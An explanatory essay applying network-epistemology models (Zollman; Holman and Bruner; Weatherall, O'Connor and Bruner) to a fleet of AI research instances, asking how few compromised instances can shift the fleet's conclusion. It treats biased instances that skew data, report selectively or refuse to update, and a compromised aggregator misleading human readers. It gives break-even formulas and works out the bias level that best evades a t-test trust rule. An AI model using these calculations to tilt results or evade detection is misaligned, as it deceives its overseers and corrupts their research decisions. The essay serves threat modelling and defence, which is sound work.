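# How few compromised model instances suffice to shift an automated research consensus

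## The question and the basic model

Network epistemology is the study of how the pattern of communication in a group affects what its members come to believe. Economists and philosophers of science developed it with people in mind, such as farmers trying a new crop, doctors comparing treatments, and scientists choosing between theories. The same models can describe AI agents that do research in parallel, and they bear on the security question of how many agents have to be biased before the whole group reaches the wrong conclusion.

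An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context, memory and tools. A fleet is many instances that work in parallel on related research questions and share their results. Suppose a laboratory uses a fleet of 100 instances to compare two methods of training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The standard method works in half of all training runs. The new method works slightly more often, but nobody knows that yet. Most of the instances are honest agents: each tests the method it believes is best, reports every result and updates on the evidence it sees. A few are biased and argue for the standard method whatever the evidence. Someone may have tampered with their instructions, or a flaw in their training may have given them the preference, but the cause doesn't affect the arithmetic. The laboratory trains its next model according to the fleet's joint conclusion. The question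 is how many of the 100 instances would have to be biased to change that conclusion.

In the models, the number of biased agents needed to shift the consensus varies widely with how much data supports each report, who sees whose reports, and exactly what the biased agents do.

### The two-armed bandit

Most of the relevant simulations descend from a model in Bala and Goyal (1998), *Learning from Neighbours*, of people who choose between actions with unknown payoffs and can watch their neighbours try them. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, applied the model to scientists and simulated small communities of them. The scientists face a two-armed bandit problem, named after slang for a slot machine, in which a player has two arms to pull and wants the one that pays out more often.

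In the training example, arm A is the standard method and arm B is the new one. Every agent knows that A succeeds half the time, so testing A again teaches them nothing. Agents know that B's success rate is either 0.5 + e or 0.5 − e, but not which. The gap, e, is the true difference in success rate between the better and the worse arm. In most of the simulations, B is better. Each agent has a credence, the probability it assigns to B being better, which starts at a random value between 0 and 1.

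1. Each agent picks the arm it currently favours: B if its credence is above 0.5, A if it is below.
2. It tries that arm n times and counts the successes. This n is the sample size.
3. It shows the result to its neighbours, meaning the agents it has a link to, and sees theirs.
4. It updates its credence by Bayes' rule on all the results in front of it, its own included.

A simulation can end in a true consensus or a false one. In a true consensus, every agent is almost certain that B is better. Zollman set the threshold at a credence of 0.9999, and *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) set it at 0.99. In a false consensus, every agent's credence that B is better has fallen below 0.5, so they all test only A. A false consensus is permanent because tests of A carry no information about B.

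The update has a simple form in log-odds. The log-odds of a credence c are ln(c/(1 − c)), which is zero at 0.5 and positive above it. Suppose an agent sees s successes in n trials of B. If B is better, the probability of that result is proportional to (0.5 + e) to the power s times (0.5 − e) to the power n − s. If B is worse, the two bases change places. Divide one by the other and nearly everything cancels, so that Bayes' rule comes down to an addition:

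change in log-odds = (2s − n) × ln((0.5 + e)/(0.5 − e))

The first factor is successes minus failures. For example, with e = 0.05 and n = 100, an agent with a credence of 0.40 favours the standard method. A neighbour then reports 53 successes in 100 runs of the new one. Successes minus failures is 6, the logarithm is about 0.2007, and the product is 1.204. The agent's log-odds rise from −0.405 to 0.799 and its credence from 0.40 to 0.69, so it tests the new method itself in the next round. The report counts in the new method's favour because 53 is above 50, even though a better method produces 55 successes on average. Had the neighbour reported 47 successes, an agent that started at 0.60 would have dropped to 0.31 and stopped testing the new method. An honest test of the better method produces 47 or fewer successes about 7 per cent of the time.

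Chance therefore makes some honest results point the wrong way, and how often this happens affects nearly everything that follows. With a gap of 0.05, about 26 per cent of honest reports on B show more failures than successes when n is 10, about 13 per cent when n is 100, and fewer than one in a thousand when n is 1,000. Zollman's simulations used a gap of 0.001 with n = 1,000, which raises the share to 46 per cent. An average report in that setting adds only 0.008 to a reader's log-odds, so raising an agent's credence from 0.5 to 0.9999 takes about 1,150 reports.

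The formula also has no term for who produced the result. Agents in the basic model take every report at face value.

### When fewer links help honest agents

A group can abandon a good option even when every agent in it is honest. In Zollman's illustration, four medical researchers have credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better than the existing one. Only the two with credences above 0.5 test it. Both get a mildly discouraging result, which has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. After all four update on both results, their credences are 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, so nobody tests the treatment again. If the treatment is better, this happens 16 per cent of the time. Had the most optimistic researcher seen only her own result, her credence would have fallen only to about 0.56 and she would have run another trial, which might have corrected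 the error.

Zollman asked what happens if agents see less, and compared three networks. In a cycle, the agents stand in a ring and each sees only the agent on either side. A wheel is a cycle in which one agent, the hub, is also linked to everyone else. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone. Network density is the share of possible links that exist. For ten agents, it is 22 per cent in the cycle, about 40 per cent in the wheel and 100 per cent in the complete network. Over 10,000 runs at each size, the cycle reached the truth most often but most slowly, while the complete network was the fastest but reached it least often. The wheel fell between them on both measures.

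The wheel's lower accuracy probably comes from its density rather than its hub. Zollman simulated every possible network of up to six agents and found that density predicted success better than any other common statistic, while inequality in the number of links did not correlate with success. In four of the five most accurate six-agent networks, cutting any link would have split the group in two. A bad batch of results made four times as many agents switch methods in the complete six-agent network as in the most accurate one. When only one agent still favoured the better option, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have none left a round later. In a sparse network, misleading results reach only a few agents at first, so someone elsewhere keeps testing the better option. Good results also reach only a few agents at first, which is why sparse networks are slow.

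Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model over a much wider range of parameters, with gaps from 0.001 to 0.2 and between 4 and 100 agents. They found that the cycle's advantage over the complete network was noticeable only when the problem was hard, with a small gap, small samples and few agents. Zollman had written that the order of the three networks holds for any setting of the parameters. The advantage never reversed, but with ten agents and n = 1,000 it was under two percentage points at a gap of 0.01 and had vanished at 0.025. Larger samples and larger groups also shrank it. At Zollman's own gap of 0.001, a complete network of 100 agents found the truth in 99.12 per cent of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle found it in every run but took 1,977 rounds. Results were similar in a later version of Zollman's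 model, in which agents can entertain any success rate for B and not just two.

Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) also use a gap as small as 0.001 in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*. They reasonably argue that a two-armed bandit is an easy problem, so a modeller has to make it artificially hard to represent the questions that people struggle with. But nobody has a good way to tell which real research question corresponds to which gap, and Rosenstock and colleagues are right that this should lower confidence in the effect outside the simulations. In his later survey, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), Zollman now makes the benefit conditional on the problem's difficulty.

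Sparse links are one of several ways to keep agents testing both options. Gabriel and O'Connor gave their agents a moderate confirmation bias, so that they sometimes ignored results that seemed unlikely given their beliefs. These groups reached the truth more often but more slowly. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer having agents explore deliberately, or requiring a minimum amount of data before any agent drops a theory, since neither makes agents ignore good data.

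This result assumes that every agent is honest. A single biased agent is enough to reverse it, making the dense network the safer of the two.

### Three kinds of biased agent

Biased agents come in three kinds, which differ in what they put in front of the others.

- A data skewer reports results drawn from a distribution shifted in favour of its conclusion. In the training example it might run the new method with badly chosen settings, so that 45 runs in 100 succeed where an honest agent would get 55. On average its report then takes away exactly as much log-odds as an honest report adds.
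- A selective reporter passes on only true results that favour its conclusion. Weatherall and colleagues, who modelled the tobacco industry's use of research, separate two forms of this. In selective sharing the agent circulates other people's unfavourable results; in biased production it runs its own honest trials and publishes only the ones it likes. Either way it lives off the supply of unlucky results, so it has plenty of material at n = 10 and almost none at n = 1,000 if the gap is 0.05.
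- A committed agent states one position and never changes it, with or without evidence.

In practice, these agents differ in what an auditor could catch. An auditor who properly repeats a data skewer's experiment will get a different answer. A selective reporter's results are all genuine, so each will pass any individual check; the fault is in the results it left out. A committed agent may give an auditor nothing to check.

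### What "shifting a consensus" can mean

Different simulations measure different kinds of damage, and a figure for one says little about another.

The simplest case is a false consensus, in which the whole group settles on the worse option. In the basic model, honest agents can wrongly abandon a better new method because they stop testing it, but they can't settle permanently on a worse one, since anyone who favours it keeps testing it and finding more evidence against it. Chance can therefore help an attacker who wants a fleet to drop a promising method, whereas an attacker who wants the fleet to adopt a bad method has to keep outweighing new honest data.

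A biased agent may also only delay a true consensus, but a laboratory that has to decide before then will act on whatever the fleet believes at the time. The delay can also be endless. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) changed the model so that agents treat evidence as less certain the further its producer's beliefs lie from their own. This is a sensible precaution against biased colleagues, but even though every agent in the simulations was honest, the groups could split into camps that never agreed, and their beliefs were typically less accurate as a result. The paper's example is chronic Lyme disease, where two groups of doctors see similar patients, read the same articles and discount each other's findings.

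In a third outcome, the researchers reach the right conclusion but their readers do not. Weatherall and colleagues added to the model policy makers, who read results but run no trials, and a propagandist who talks only to the policy makers. In many settings the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. In an AI fleet, the equivalent reader is the human team that sees a summary, or an aggregator, which is an agent that selects or summarises others' findings for a reader. Checking the research agents' beliefs would not reveal this failure.

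The last outcome is a flipped convention, such as a change in the name for a concept or the format for reporting results. Neither option is better, and it matters only that everyone uses the same one. The population has already settled on one option, and a committed minority tries to move it to the other. No incoming evidence leads the group back to its original choice, so experiments on conventions measure a critical fraction, the share of committed agents at which the population switches. That fraction does not estimate how many agents it takes to overturn a finding that others can test.

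### Heads and evidence

In the bandit model, agents influence each other only through evidence, and five per cent of the agents need not supply five per cent of it. Bala and Goyal's agents update on the outcomes their neighbours obtain and infer nothing from which option the neighbours chose. A committed agent that announces "A is better" a thousand times but never reports a trial of B therefore has no effect on the others.

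In other models, agents respond to each other's opinions, so the number of agents holding a view does matter. Zollman's survey describes one in which each agent adopts the view that most of its neighbours hold, and another in which each agent averages its neighbours' views. Neither includes outside evidence, and agents with more links have more influence because their opinions reach more neighbours. A fleet of language models could behave like these models or like those based on shared evidence, depending on whether its members read only each other's conclusions or also each other's data.

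Even when agents respond only to evidence, a few can mislead the rest if everyone sees their results. In a 1996 version of their paper, Bala and Goyal imagine an infinite line of agents who each see the agent on either side, plus five agents, called the Royal Family, whom everybody sees. Suppose B succeeds 60 per cent of the time, each agent tries it once a round, and everyone starts with a credence between 0.50 and 0.69. If all five royals fail on their first try, every other agent sees five failures against at most three successes, its own and its two neighbours'. Two net failures are enough to push a credence of 0.69 below one half, so the whole society abandons the better option after a single round. The probability of this is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about one per cent. It can happen even though most of the infinitely many agents succeeded with B, and the five royals were honest and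 made up a vanishing share of the population.

Suppose five of the 100 instances in the fleet are data skewers and 60 of the 95 honest ones currently favour the standard method. Those 60 produce no evidence about the new method, so the skewers supply 5 of the 40 reports on it, or 12.5 per cent. If each skewer runs 1,000 trials and each honest agent runs 100, the skewers supply 5,000 of the 8,500 trials, or 59 per cent. Repetition can raise the share further. In Weatherall and colleagues' model, policy makers sometimes receive one result twice, from the scientist who produced it and from the propagandist who forwards it, and count it both times.

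## One researcher with skewed data: the Holman and Bruner simulation

Once every honest agent has stopped testing an option, a biased agent supplies all the new evidence on it. Holman and Bruner (2015) simulated this situation in *The problem of intransigently biased agents*. In their model, six honest doctors share results with one drug company whose data are skewed. Even if the doctors start with the right answer, they end up abandoning it.

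The historical case behind the model is diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Holman (2015), in *The Fundamental Antagonism*, a dissertation that includes the paper as a chapter, reports that by 1954 four randomised trials with over 2,000 women had found no benefit, and the largest had found more miscarriages with the drug than without it. Doctors still wrote roughly 100,000 prescriptions a year throughout the 1960s, and US regulators did not advise against its use in pregnancy until 1971. Holman attributes most of this to the manufacturers, who kept reaching doctors through advertisements, sales visits and a free reference book whose entries they supplied. What doctors told the sales representatives could not change the manufacturers' message.

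### Six doctors and a company

Drug A cures 51 per cent of patients. Drug B, which the company sells, cures 50 per cent, a gap of 0.01. (Unlike in the training example, B is the worse drug here.) The doctors know neither rate. Each doctor keeps a running tally of successes and failures for both drugs, and estimates a drug's cure rate by dividing its successes by its successes plus failures.

1. Each doctor gives n patients the drug that she currently estimates to be better.
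2. The company tests B, and only B, on the same number of patients. It reports results drawn from a distribution with a success rate of 0.50 + b, where b is the size of its bias.
3. Each doctor sees her own results, her neighbours' results and the company's.
4. She adds all of them to her tallies at face value.

The company skews its data. Holman and Bruner meant the shift to represent the many small ways manufacturers bias their trials.

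The doctors never experiment for the sake of learning. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor has seen 5,566 recoveries in 10,000 patients on one drug and 10 in 20 on the other. Twenty patients are too few to judge the second drug reliably, but she won't try it unless her estimate of the first drops below 50 per cent. Holman and Bruner defend this rule as plausible for doctors who think it unethical to give a patient the drug that looks worse. Under the same rule, honest testing of one drug stops as soon as every doctor prefers the other.

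Holman and Bruner focused on the case they considered worst, in which the company promotes the inferior drug and every doctor sees its reports.

### Why the doctors do not stay with the better drug

Suppose b is 0.03 and every doctor starts with accurate estimates, 0.51 for A and 0.50 for B, so all six prescribe A. The only new data on B then come from the company and average 0.53, so the doctors' estimates of B gradually rise. When one doctor's estimate of B passes her estimate of A, she switches to B.

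Her switch produces honest data on B for the first time in a while, and her neighbours see that her patients recover half the time. One honest tester isn't enough, because equal numbers of trials at 0.53 and 0.50 average 0.515, which still looks better than A. With two honest testers the average is 0.51, level with A. With three it is 0.5075, and any doctor who sees all three will drift back to A. This agrees with the paper, where a doctor and two of her neighbours can offset the company. But once they have all gone back to A, the company is again the only source of data on B, and the process starts over.

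A long record of honest trials on B delays the first switch but doesn't prevent it. If the doctors' estimate of 0.50 rests on 10,000 honest trials, the company needs a little over 5,000 trials of its own to raise the estimate above 0.51. If b is 0.08, it needs about 1,430.

Holman and Bruner conclude that a biased agent prevents the community from ever converging to the truth. This holds only if the bias b is larger than the gap, the company never stops reporting, and the doctors never stop listening. A company with a bias of 0.005, for example, would report an average of 0.505 for B, so the doctors would never have a reason to leave A.

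Unlike agents in a false consensus, these doctors abandon the worse option for good reasons, but they keep hearing about it from someone who wants them to return to it. The laboratory's fleet is in the same position when the honest instances have compared two training methods, correctly settled on one and moved on, while a compromised instance keeps filing results on the other.

### Why more links help

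Holman and Bruner ran the simulation for 2,000 rounds and counted how often the doctors used the better drug in the last 1,000. When the six doctors were arranged in a ring, each also linked to the biased company at the centre, they used the better drug 42 per cent of the time. When every doctor could see every other doctor's results, the figure was 63 per cent. Between these two arrangements, it rose with the number of links. Zollman's finding that sparse networks are more accurate therefore no longer holds once a participant who skews data joins the group.

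These percentages are averages over time, because the doctors kept changing their minds. At a random moment, on average more than a third of the doctors in the densest network would have favored the wrong drug.

Holman and Bruner argue that density has this effect because honest results on B reach more people in a denser network, so fewer doctors have to spend their time producing them. By the arithmetic of the previous example, two honest testers of B balance the company's results at b = 0.03. Everyone in the complete network sees the same testers, so the group stays close to two of the six doctors on B and four on A. That would put use of the better drug at about 67 per cent, close to the reported 63.

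On the wheel a doctor sees only herself and the two doctors beside her, so she needs two testers of B among those three before the company's pull on her is cancelled. Most of the ring has to do this work. Depending on how the testers happen to fall around it, between a third and a half of the prescriptions would be for A, and the reported 42 per cent lies in that range. (This assumes that the simulation kept the bias of 0.03 from the worked example.)

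A sparse network still protects doctors from each other's unlucky results, as it did in Zollman's model, but not from the company, which is linked to every doctor in both networks. Holman and Bruner added links only between honest doctors. Their simulation doesn't cover the case where the biased agent is an ordinary member of the ring with two neighbours, in which extra links would spread its reports as well as the honest ones.

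### The break-even share

The paper gives no general formula for how much evidence a data skewer has to supply, but one follows from its set-up. Let q be the company's share of all the trials of B that a doctor has seen. The rest are honest and average 0.50, while the company's average 0.50 + b, so together they average 0.50 + qb. The doctor will prefer B in the long run if this exceeds 0.51, which means if qb is greater than the gap. The two are equal at the break-even share:

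break-even share = gap / b

In the simplest case, with equal sample sizes and every agent testing B and seeing every report, the share of trials equals the share of agents. At b = 0.03 the share is one third, or one company to two honest doctors. Adding a third doctor lowers the company's share to a quarter, which is why three doctors are enough to turn opinion around.

At b = 0.08 the break-even share is one eighth, so it takes seven honest testers to balance one company, and six doctors are too few. Even if all six test B and share all their results, the company still supplies one seventh of the evidence, and the average report on B is 0.511. The doctors keep believing that B is better, even though the data from their own patients show otherwise. In the simulations, doctors in the fixed network almost never came to prescribe the better drug at this bias.

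The formula also fits the data-skewing agent in the training example. The gap there was 0.05 and the bias 0.10, so the break-even share is one half. This is the expected result, because the agent's average report exactly cancels an honest one.

By the same formula, each biased agent keeps (b / gap) − 1 honest agents on the worse option, which is two at b = 0.03 and seven at b = 0.08. In a community of 60 doctors who all see each other's results, one company with a bias of 0.08 would keep about seven doctors on the worse drug, and the other 53 could use the better one. If the same 60 doctors formed a ring around the company, each would still see only three honest sources, and the company would win over all of them, as it does with six. Adding honest agents helps only if their results reach the agents who need them, so the relevant share is the proportion of biased sources among those each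 agent sees.

The break-even share is measured in trials rather than group members, so a small minority can exceed it by running larger samples or when few honest members are testing, as with the five skewers in the fleet of 100. The formula uses averages, so it describes where beliefs drift over many rounds. In a short run with small samples, luck can easily matter more.

### Learning whom to trust

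Holman and Bruner say the doctors run into trouble because they give the company's results as much weight as anyone else's. In a second version of the model, the doctors adjust how much weight they give each source.

Each doctor has one bin for every doctor, including herself, and one for the company. Each bin starts with between 0 and 100 balls, and a source's weight is its share of the balls. In Holman's example, a doctor has 10 balls in her own bin and 20 and 30 in the bins of two colleagues, so she weights the three sets of results by one sixth, two sixths and three sixths. She multiplies each source's numbers by its weight before adding them to her tallies.

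After each round she compares every source's report with what she already believes, using a one-sample t-test. The t-score measures how far the reported success rate lies from her own estimate, in units of the variation that chance alone would produce. An honest report scores beyond 1.96 in either direction only about 5 per cent of the time if her estimate is correct. She then changes the number of balls in the bin by

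Λ × (1.96 − |t|)

where Λ is a positive constant. Reports close to her belief earn a source trust, and reports far from it cost trust.

For example, a doctor correctly believes that B cures half of its patients, and a company has b = 0.08, so its reports average 0.58. If each report covers 500 patients, that average has a t-score of about 3.6, and the company's bin loses about 1.6Λ a round while an honest colleague's gains about 1.2Λ. If each report covers only 50 patients, the t-score is about 1.1, well within what chance could produce, and the company gains trust. It gains less than an honest colleague, and if the doctor's belief does not change, the company ends up with about 60 per cent of a colleague's weight.

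With b at 0.08, doctors who could adjust their trust used the better drug 80 per cent of the time, while those in the fixed network almost never used it. In one common outcome, every doctor gave the company no weight and the other doctors roughly equal weight. Groups virtually never converged on the wrong drug. Holman and Bruner tried biases from 0 to 0.15 and sample sizes of 50, 100, 250 and 500, and the doctors did better with larger samples. They also did better when the company's bias was very large, because a wild exaggeration is noticeable even in a small trial.

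A larger bias therefore lowers the share of evidence a data skewer needs but makes the bias easier to detect. The table shows this trade-off for drugs with a gap of 0.01 and a doctor who correctly believes that B's success rate is 0.50. The last column gives the approximate sample size above which the company's average report fails the t-test.

| Bias (b) | Break-even share | Honest testers that balance one company | Sample size needed for detection |
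|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1/2 | 1 | 2,400 |
| 0.03 | 1/3 | 2 | 1,070 |
| 0.05 | 1/5 | 4 | 380 |
| 0.08 | 1/8 | 7 | 150 |
| 0.15 | 1/15 | 14 | 40 |

A bias of 0.03 passes the test on average at every sample size in the simulations, and it is three times what the company needs to make B look better than A. The rule tests each round's report separately, so a company whose results are slightly too high in every round is never flagged. Pooling all of a source's reports before testing them would catch much smaller biases, provided the doctor had a reliable figure to compare them with. For example, 20 reports of 500 patients add up to 10,000 trials, enough to expose a bias of 0.01.

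Partial distrust also protects the doctors less than it seems to. As long as some doctors test B, halving the company's weight halves the number of honest testers needed to balance it. But if nobody else tests B, a company with any weight above zero will still raise the doctors' estimates towards 0.58, only more slowly. The doctors will stay away from B permanently only if the company's weight falls to zero.

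### When the biased agent has shaped the belief

The learned-trust version can also end badly, with a minority of doctors still listening to both their colleagues and the company. Holman and Bruner say this happens because the company helped form these doctors' view of the drug, so its reports don't seem unusual to them.

The trust rule itself produces this. Suppose the company's reports have already moved a doctor's estimate of B to 0.55, with 500 patients to a report. The company's average report of 0.58 now scores about 1.4 and gains trust, while an honest colleague who tests B and reports 0.50 scores about −2.2 and loses trust. The doctor still listens to colleagues who prescribe A, because their results match her expectations, but the company misleads her only about B, and there she lowers her trust in the colleagues whose results could correct her.

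The t-test measures agreement with the doctor, which is a good guide to accuracy only if the doctor is already roughly right. The defence should therefore work best when honest agents have collected a lot of data on an option before the biased agent starts reporting on it, and worst on new options, where later reports are judged against the first ones.

Holman and Bruner's rule is similar to the distrust rule that split honest scientists into camps in O'Connor and Weatherall's model. It is safer in one respect, since it compares a colleague's data with the doctor's belief and ignores what the colleague thinks. Two sources who keep supplying the same evidence end up with the same weight, whoever they are. But where beliefs already differ by more than the noise in the data, both rules lead people to favour those who confirm what they think.

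*Network effects of advisor choice*, a study of simulated advice-taking, describes an earlier model that makes the condition more precise. In that model, agents who had no feedback on whether they were right benefited from treating agreement as a sign of accuracy, provided that their biases were uncorrelated. Where feedback was infrequent, agents formed separate camps, trusting others who shared their bias. A fleet of AI agents may not meet the condition of uncorrelated biases. If the instances are copies of one model, they may well share their biases, and a biased report that matches a shared inclination will look trustworthy to all of them at once.

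### Other ways to discount a biased source

Agents can avoid the problem of agreement if they sometimes find out who was right. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte model agents that gradually give more weight to peers who outperform them. The simulations drew on a large set of real human probability judgments. Agents learned to defer to better performers from their own experience alone, and they learned faster when they also shared reputations. However, scoring performance requires knowing the answers. A laboratory could test its instances on questions it has already settled, but an instance biased on only one topic would pass every test on the others.

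Medicine has a simpler signal, since trials usually have a known sponsor. Holman cites a review of 56 manufacturer-funded trials of arthritis drugs, all of which found the sponsor's product at least as good as the comparison drug. The British advisory agency NICE considered giving industry-funded studies less weight but decided against it. Holman thinks something like the learned-trust rule may be better than the usual practice of treating all equally well-designed trials alike, and he would give extra weight to results that go against the sponsor's commercial interest. Neither kind of weighting by sponsor is easy to apply to a fleet in which nobody knows which instances are compromised.

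Discounting individual sources also does little about data that look honest but are incomplete, a problem that Weatherall, Bruner and colleagues later modelled. Bruner and Holman (2019) turned to a statistical remedy in *Self-correction in science*, comparing methods of meta-analysis (pooling many studies into one estimate) in a literature where some results go unpublished. They were replying to an argument that the social structure of science makes self-correction unlikely. They contend that science can correct itself, but only if researchers aim at the truth and keep developing new tools of inference.

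The company in the 2015 simulations is a weaker opponent than a real one because its bias is fixed in advance. Holman acknowledges that neither side in the model can change its strategy, and the rest of his dissertation describes medical research as an arms race in which both sides adapt. For example, when doctors began to pay more attention to research, drug companies moved more of their marketing money into biased trials.

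A company that understood the trust rule would choose its bias to suit the sample size. If the doctors' estimates stay near 0.50, a rough calculation puts the most damaging bias at about 0.075 when each report covers 50 patients. The company's data would then offset the data from about four honest doctors, even after the company lost some of the doctors' trust. With 500 patients per report, the most damaging bias would be a little under 0.03, and the company would offset only about one honest doctor.

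## Selective reporting of true results: the tobacco strategy simulation

The selective reporter in the model by Weatherall and colleagues never skews its data, unlike Holman and Bruner's drug company. They based it on the American tobacco industry. In December 1953, as evidence that cigarettes cause cancer was reaching the public, the heads of six tobacco companies agreed to use science to fight that evidence. The research committee they set up the next year sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that promoted independent studies favourable to smoking and questioned the others. The industry also funded studies and published the favourable ones. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who documented this in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), call it the Tobacco Strategy.

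History alone can't easily show how much the strategy achieved, because smoking was popular and the companies also gave money to politicians. A simulation can remove those other causes and leave only the selection of evidence.

### The model

The scientists are honest agents who play the bandit game described earlier, with B as the better arm. They share results in a ring or a complete network until they agree.

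The policy makers, who only read results, start sceptical of B, with credences spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, averaging 0.25. Each listens to a fixed number of the scientists. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and talks to every policy maker. In the first version of the model, selective sharing, it forwards only those results on B from each round that have more failures than successes. The policy makers take everything they receive at face value and update on it using Bayes' rule.

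Weatherall and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times, with 4 to 50 scientists, samples of 1 to 1,000 trials, and success rates for B from 0.51 to 0.7. They recorded what the policy makers believed when every scientist had a credence above 0.99 that B is better. They left out runs in which the scientists got it wrong, which were never more than 10 per cent.

In the training example, the propagandist is a compromised aggregator that reports to the people who decide how to train the next model. It never influences the instances that run the tests.

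### How many scientists a reader has to consult

With 20 scientists in a ring, 10 trials per study and a success rate of 0.55, policy makers who heard only from scientists ended up holding the correct view, with slightly less confidence than the scientists. Once the propagandist joined in, the policy makers became wrongly convinced that A was better. The more scientists they consulted, the weaker this effect was.

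The update rule shows where the balance tips. (The calculation isn't in the paper, and neither are the break-even figures in the rest of this section.) A report moves a reader's log-odds in proportion to its successes minus its failures, so it's enough to count those. An honest study of 10 trials produces 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures on average, a net gain of 1 for B. But about 26 per cent of these studies have four successes or fewer. Weighting each of those results by its probability gives the net failures that an average study hands to the propagandist:

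2 × 0.160 + 4 × 0.075 + 6 × 0.023 + 8 × 0.004 + 10 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.79

If all 20 scientists test B, the propagandist forwards about five results a round, containing about 15.8 net failures. A reader gets one net success, on average, from each scientist she consults, so she has to consult about 15.8 of the 20, or 79 per cent, to offset those failures. If only some of the scientists are testing B, the net failures and net successes she receives fall in the same proportion, so the percentage doesn't change.

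A larger gap in success rates makes readers harder to fool, because fewer studies favor the worse option. In the paper's simulations, 20 scientists in a ring ran 10 trials each, and the beliefs of policy makers who consulted half of them became accurate as B's success rate rose. By the arithmetic above, the evidence such a policy maker sees starts to favor B, on balance, at a success rate of about 0.57.

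Sample size has an even stronger effect, because the share of misleading studies at this success rate falls from 26 per cent with 10 trials to 13 per cent with 100 and almost none with 1,000. Between 10 and 100 trials, the net failures in each misleading study rise from about three to six, but the net successes in an average honest study rise from 1 to 10. Weatherall and colleagues tested this with 10 scientists in a complete network and policy makers who consulted nine of them. With large enough samples, the propagandist could do almost nothing. The tipping point for these policy makers should lie between 5 and 10 trials per study.

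The paper notes that, surprisingly, the chance of a misleading result can rise with sample size when studies are very small. Ties probably explain this. At a success rate of 0.55, half of all two-trial studies have one success and one failure, so they favour neither method, and only 20 per cent favour A.

Adding scientists doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a reader has time to follow only 10 scientists. If the field has 12, she is just about safe at 10 trials per study. If it has 50, she still hears from only 10, but the propagandist has about four times as many unlucky results to choose from. This should concern a laboratory that plans to add model instances while the same few people read the output.

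Dividing the same work among more scientists also gives the propagandist more to use. Weatherall and colleagues fixed the community's total at 100 trials a round and varied how many scientists shared them. Ten scientists with 10 trials each produce about 7.9 net failures for the propagandist, while two scientists with 50 trials each produce about 2, although the honest total is the same. Weatherall and colleagues therefore recommend that funders pay for a few large studies, or that scientists combine small ones before publishing. A laboratory could easily combine its results by pooling its instances' runs before any aggregator receives them.

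### The tug of war

The paper describes the two influences on a policy maker as a tug of war. Her credence in B after a round is, on average,

B(t+1) = Y_P × Y_S × B(t)

where Y_S is the effect of the scientists she consults, always above 1, and Y_P is the effect of the propagandist, always below 1. If the product is above 1, her belief drifts towards the truth, and if it is below 1, it drifts away. The formula is an approximation that works best when beliefs change slowly. In log-odds the product becomes a sum, and the two pulls no longer depend on what she currently believes.

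In the setting with 20 scientists, 10 trials each and a success rate of 0.55, suppose a reader starts with a credence of 0.25. If she consults 10 scientists, their results add about 2.01 to her log-odds each round and the propagandist subtracts 3.18. Her credence falls to 0.09 after one average round and to 0.003 after four. If she consults all 20, the scientists' results add 4.01 while the propagandist, doing the same thing as before, still subtracts 3.18, and her credence rises to 0.90 after four rounds.

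Each round moves a policy maker's belief in the same direction on average, so a longer debate helps whichever side is winning. Weatherall and colleagues showed this by comparing scientists connected in a ring, who settle the question slowly, with scientists in a complete network, who settle it quickly. With a success rate of 0.7 and 20 trials per study, the scientists were winning, and policy makers did better with the ring because they had more time to learn. With a success rate of 0.55 and 5 trials per study, the propagandist was winning, and policy makers did better with the complete network because the debate ended sooner.

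This complicates the case for sparse networks. In Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations with 100 scientists and a gap of 0.001, the ring was less than one percentage point more accurate than the complete network but took about a hundred times as long. At that gap, and with 1,000 trials per study, a propagandist's selectively shared results would outweigh the honest evidence even for a reader who consulted everyone, so the propagandist would have that extra time to influence the scientists' readers.

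But dense networks aren't always better for the public. Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers modelled the same relationship in *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake*. In their model, when the agents were unbiased, a highly connected scientific network lowered the chance that the public favoured the correct theory.

### Running studies and hiding the good ones

In the second version, biased production, the propagandist runs its own honest trials of B and publishes only the studies that favour A. Weatherall and colleagues varied its budget from that of one scientist to that of the whole community.

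Adding scientists now always works against the propagandist, because the propagandist no longer publishes their unlucky results. A larger budget helps the propagandist. In these simulations, 10 scientists ran 10 trials each, policy makers consulted half of the scientists, and B's success rate was 0.55. If the budget is renewed every round, the propagandist should overtake the scientists at about 63 trials a round, slightly more than the 60 that six scientists can run.

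The propagandist does best by dividing its trials into the smallest possible studies. In the paper's example, a propagandist with 1,000 trials can treat each one as a separate study, publish every failure and withhold every success, so that B appears never to have worked. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly leave it with nothing to publish.

The same trick determines the break-even share, the share of all trials on B at which the selective reporter's average pull cancels that of the honest agents. Let x be that share, and d the number of net failures it publishes per trial it runs. An honest trial adds 2e net successes on average, where e is the gap. The two sides balance when x × d = (1 − x) × 2e, which gives

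break-even share = 2e / (2e + d)

With single-trial studies, d is the chance of a failure, 0.5 − e, and the formula becomes 2e / (0.5 + e). The table gives the results for a propagandist with 1,000 trials. In the middle columns, the success rate is 0.55.

| How it splits 1,000 trials | Studies published | Net failures published | Honest trials needed to cancel them | Break-even share at 0.55 | Break-even share at 0.51 |
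|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 studies of 1 | 450 | 450 | 4,500 | 18% | 4% |
| 100 studies of 10 | 26 | 79 | 792 | 56% | 15% |
| 10 studies of 100 | 1.3 | 8.2 | 82 | 92% | 39% |
| 1 study of 1,000 | under 0.001 | 0.006 | under 1 | over 99.9% | 80% |

The only study size in the formula is the selective reporter's. Honest agents who publish everything contribute the same average pull per trial no matter how they divide their trials into studies. Large honest studies therefore give no protection against this version of the strategy unless the rules also require everyone else, including the selective reporter, to run large studies.

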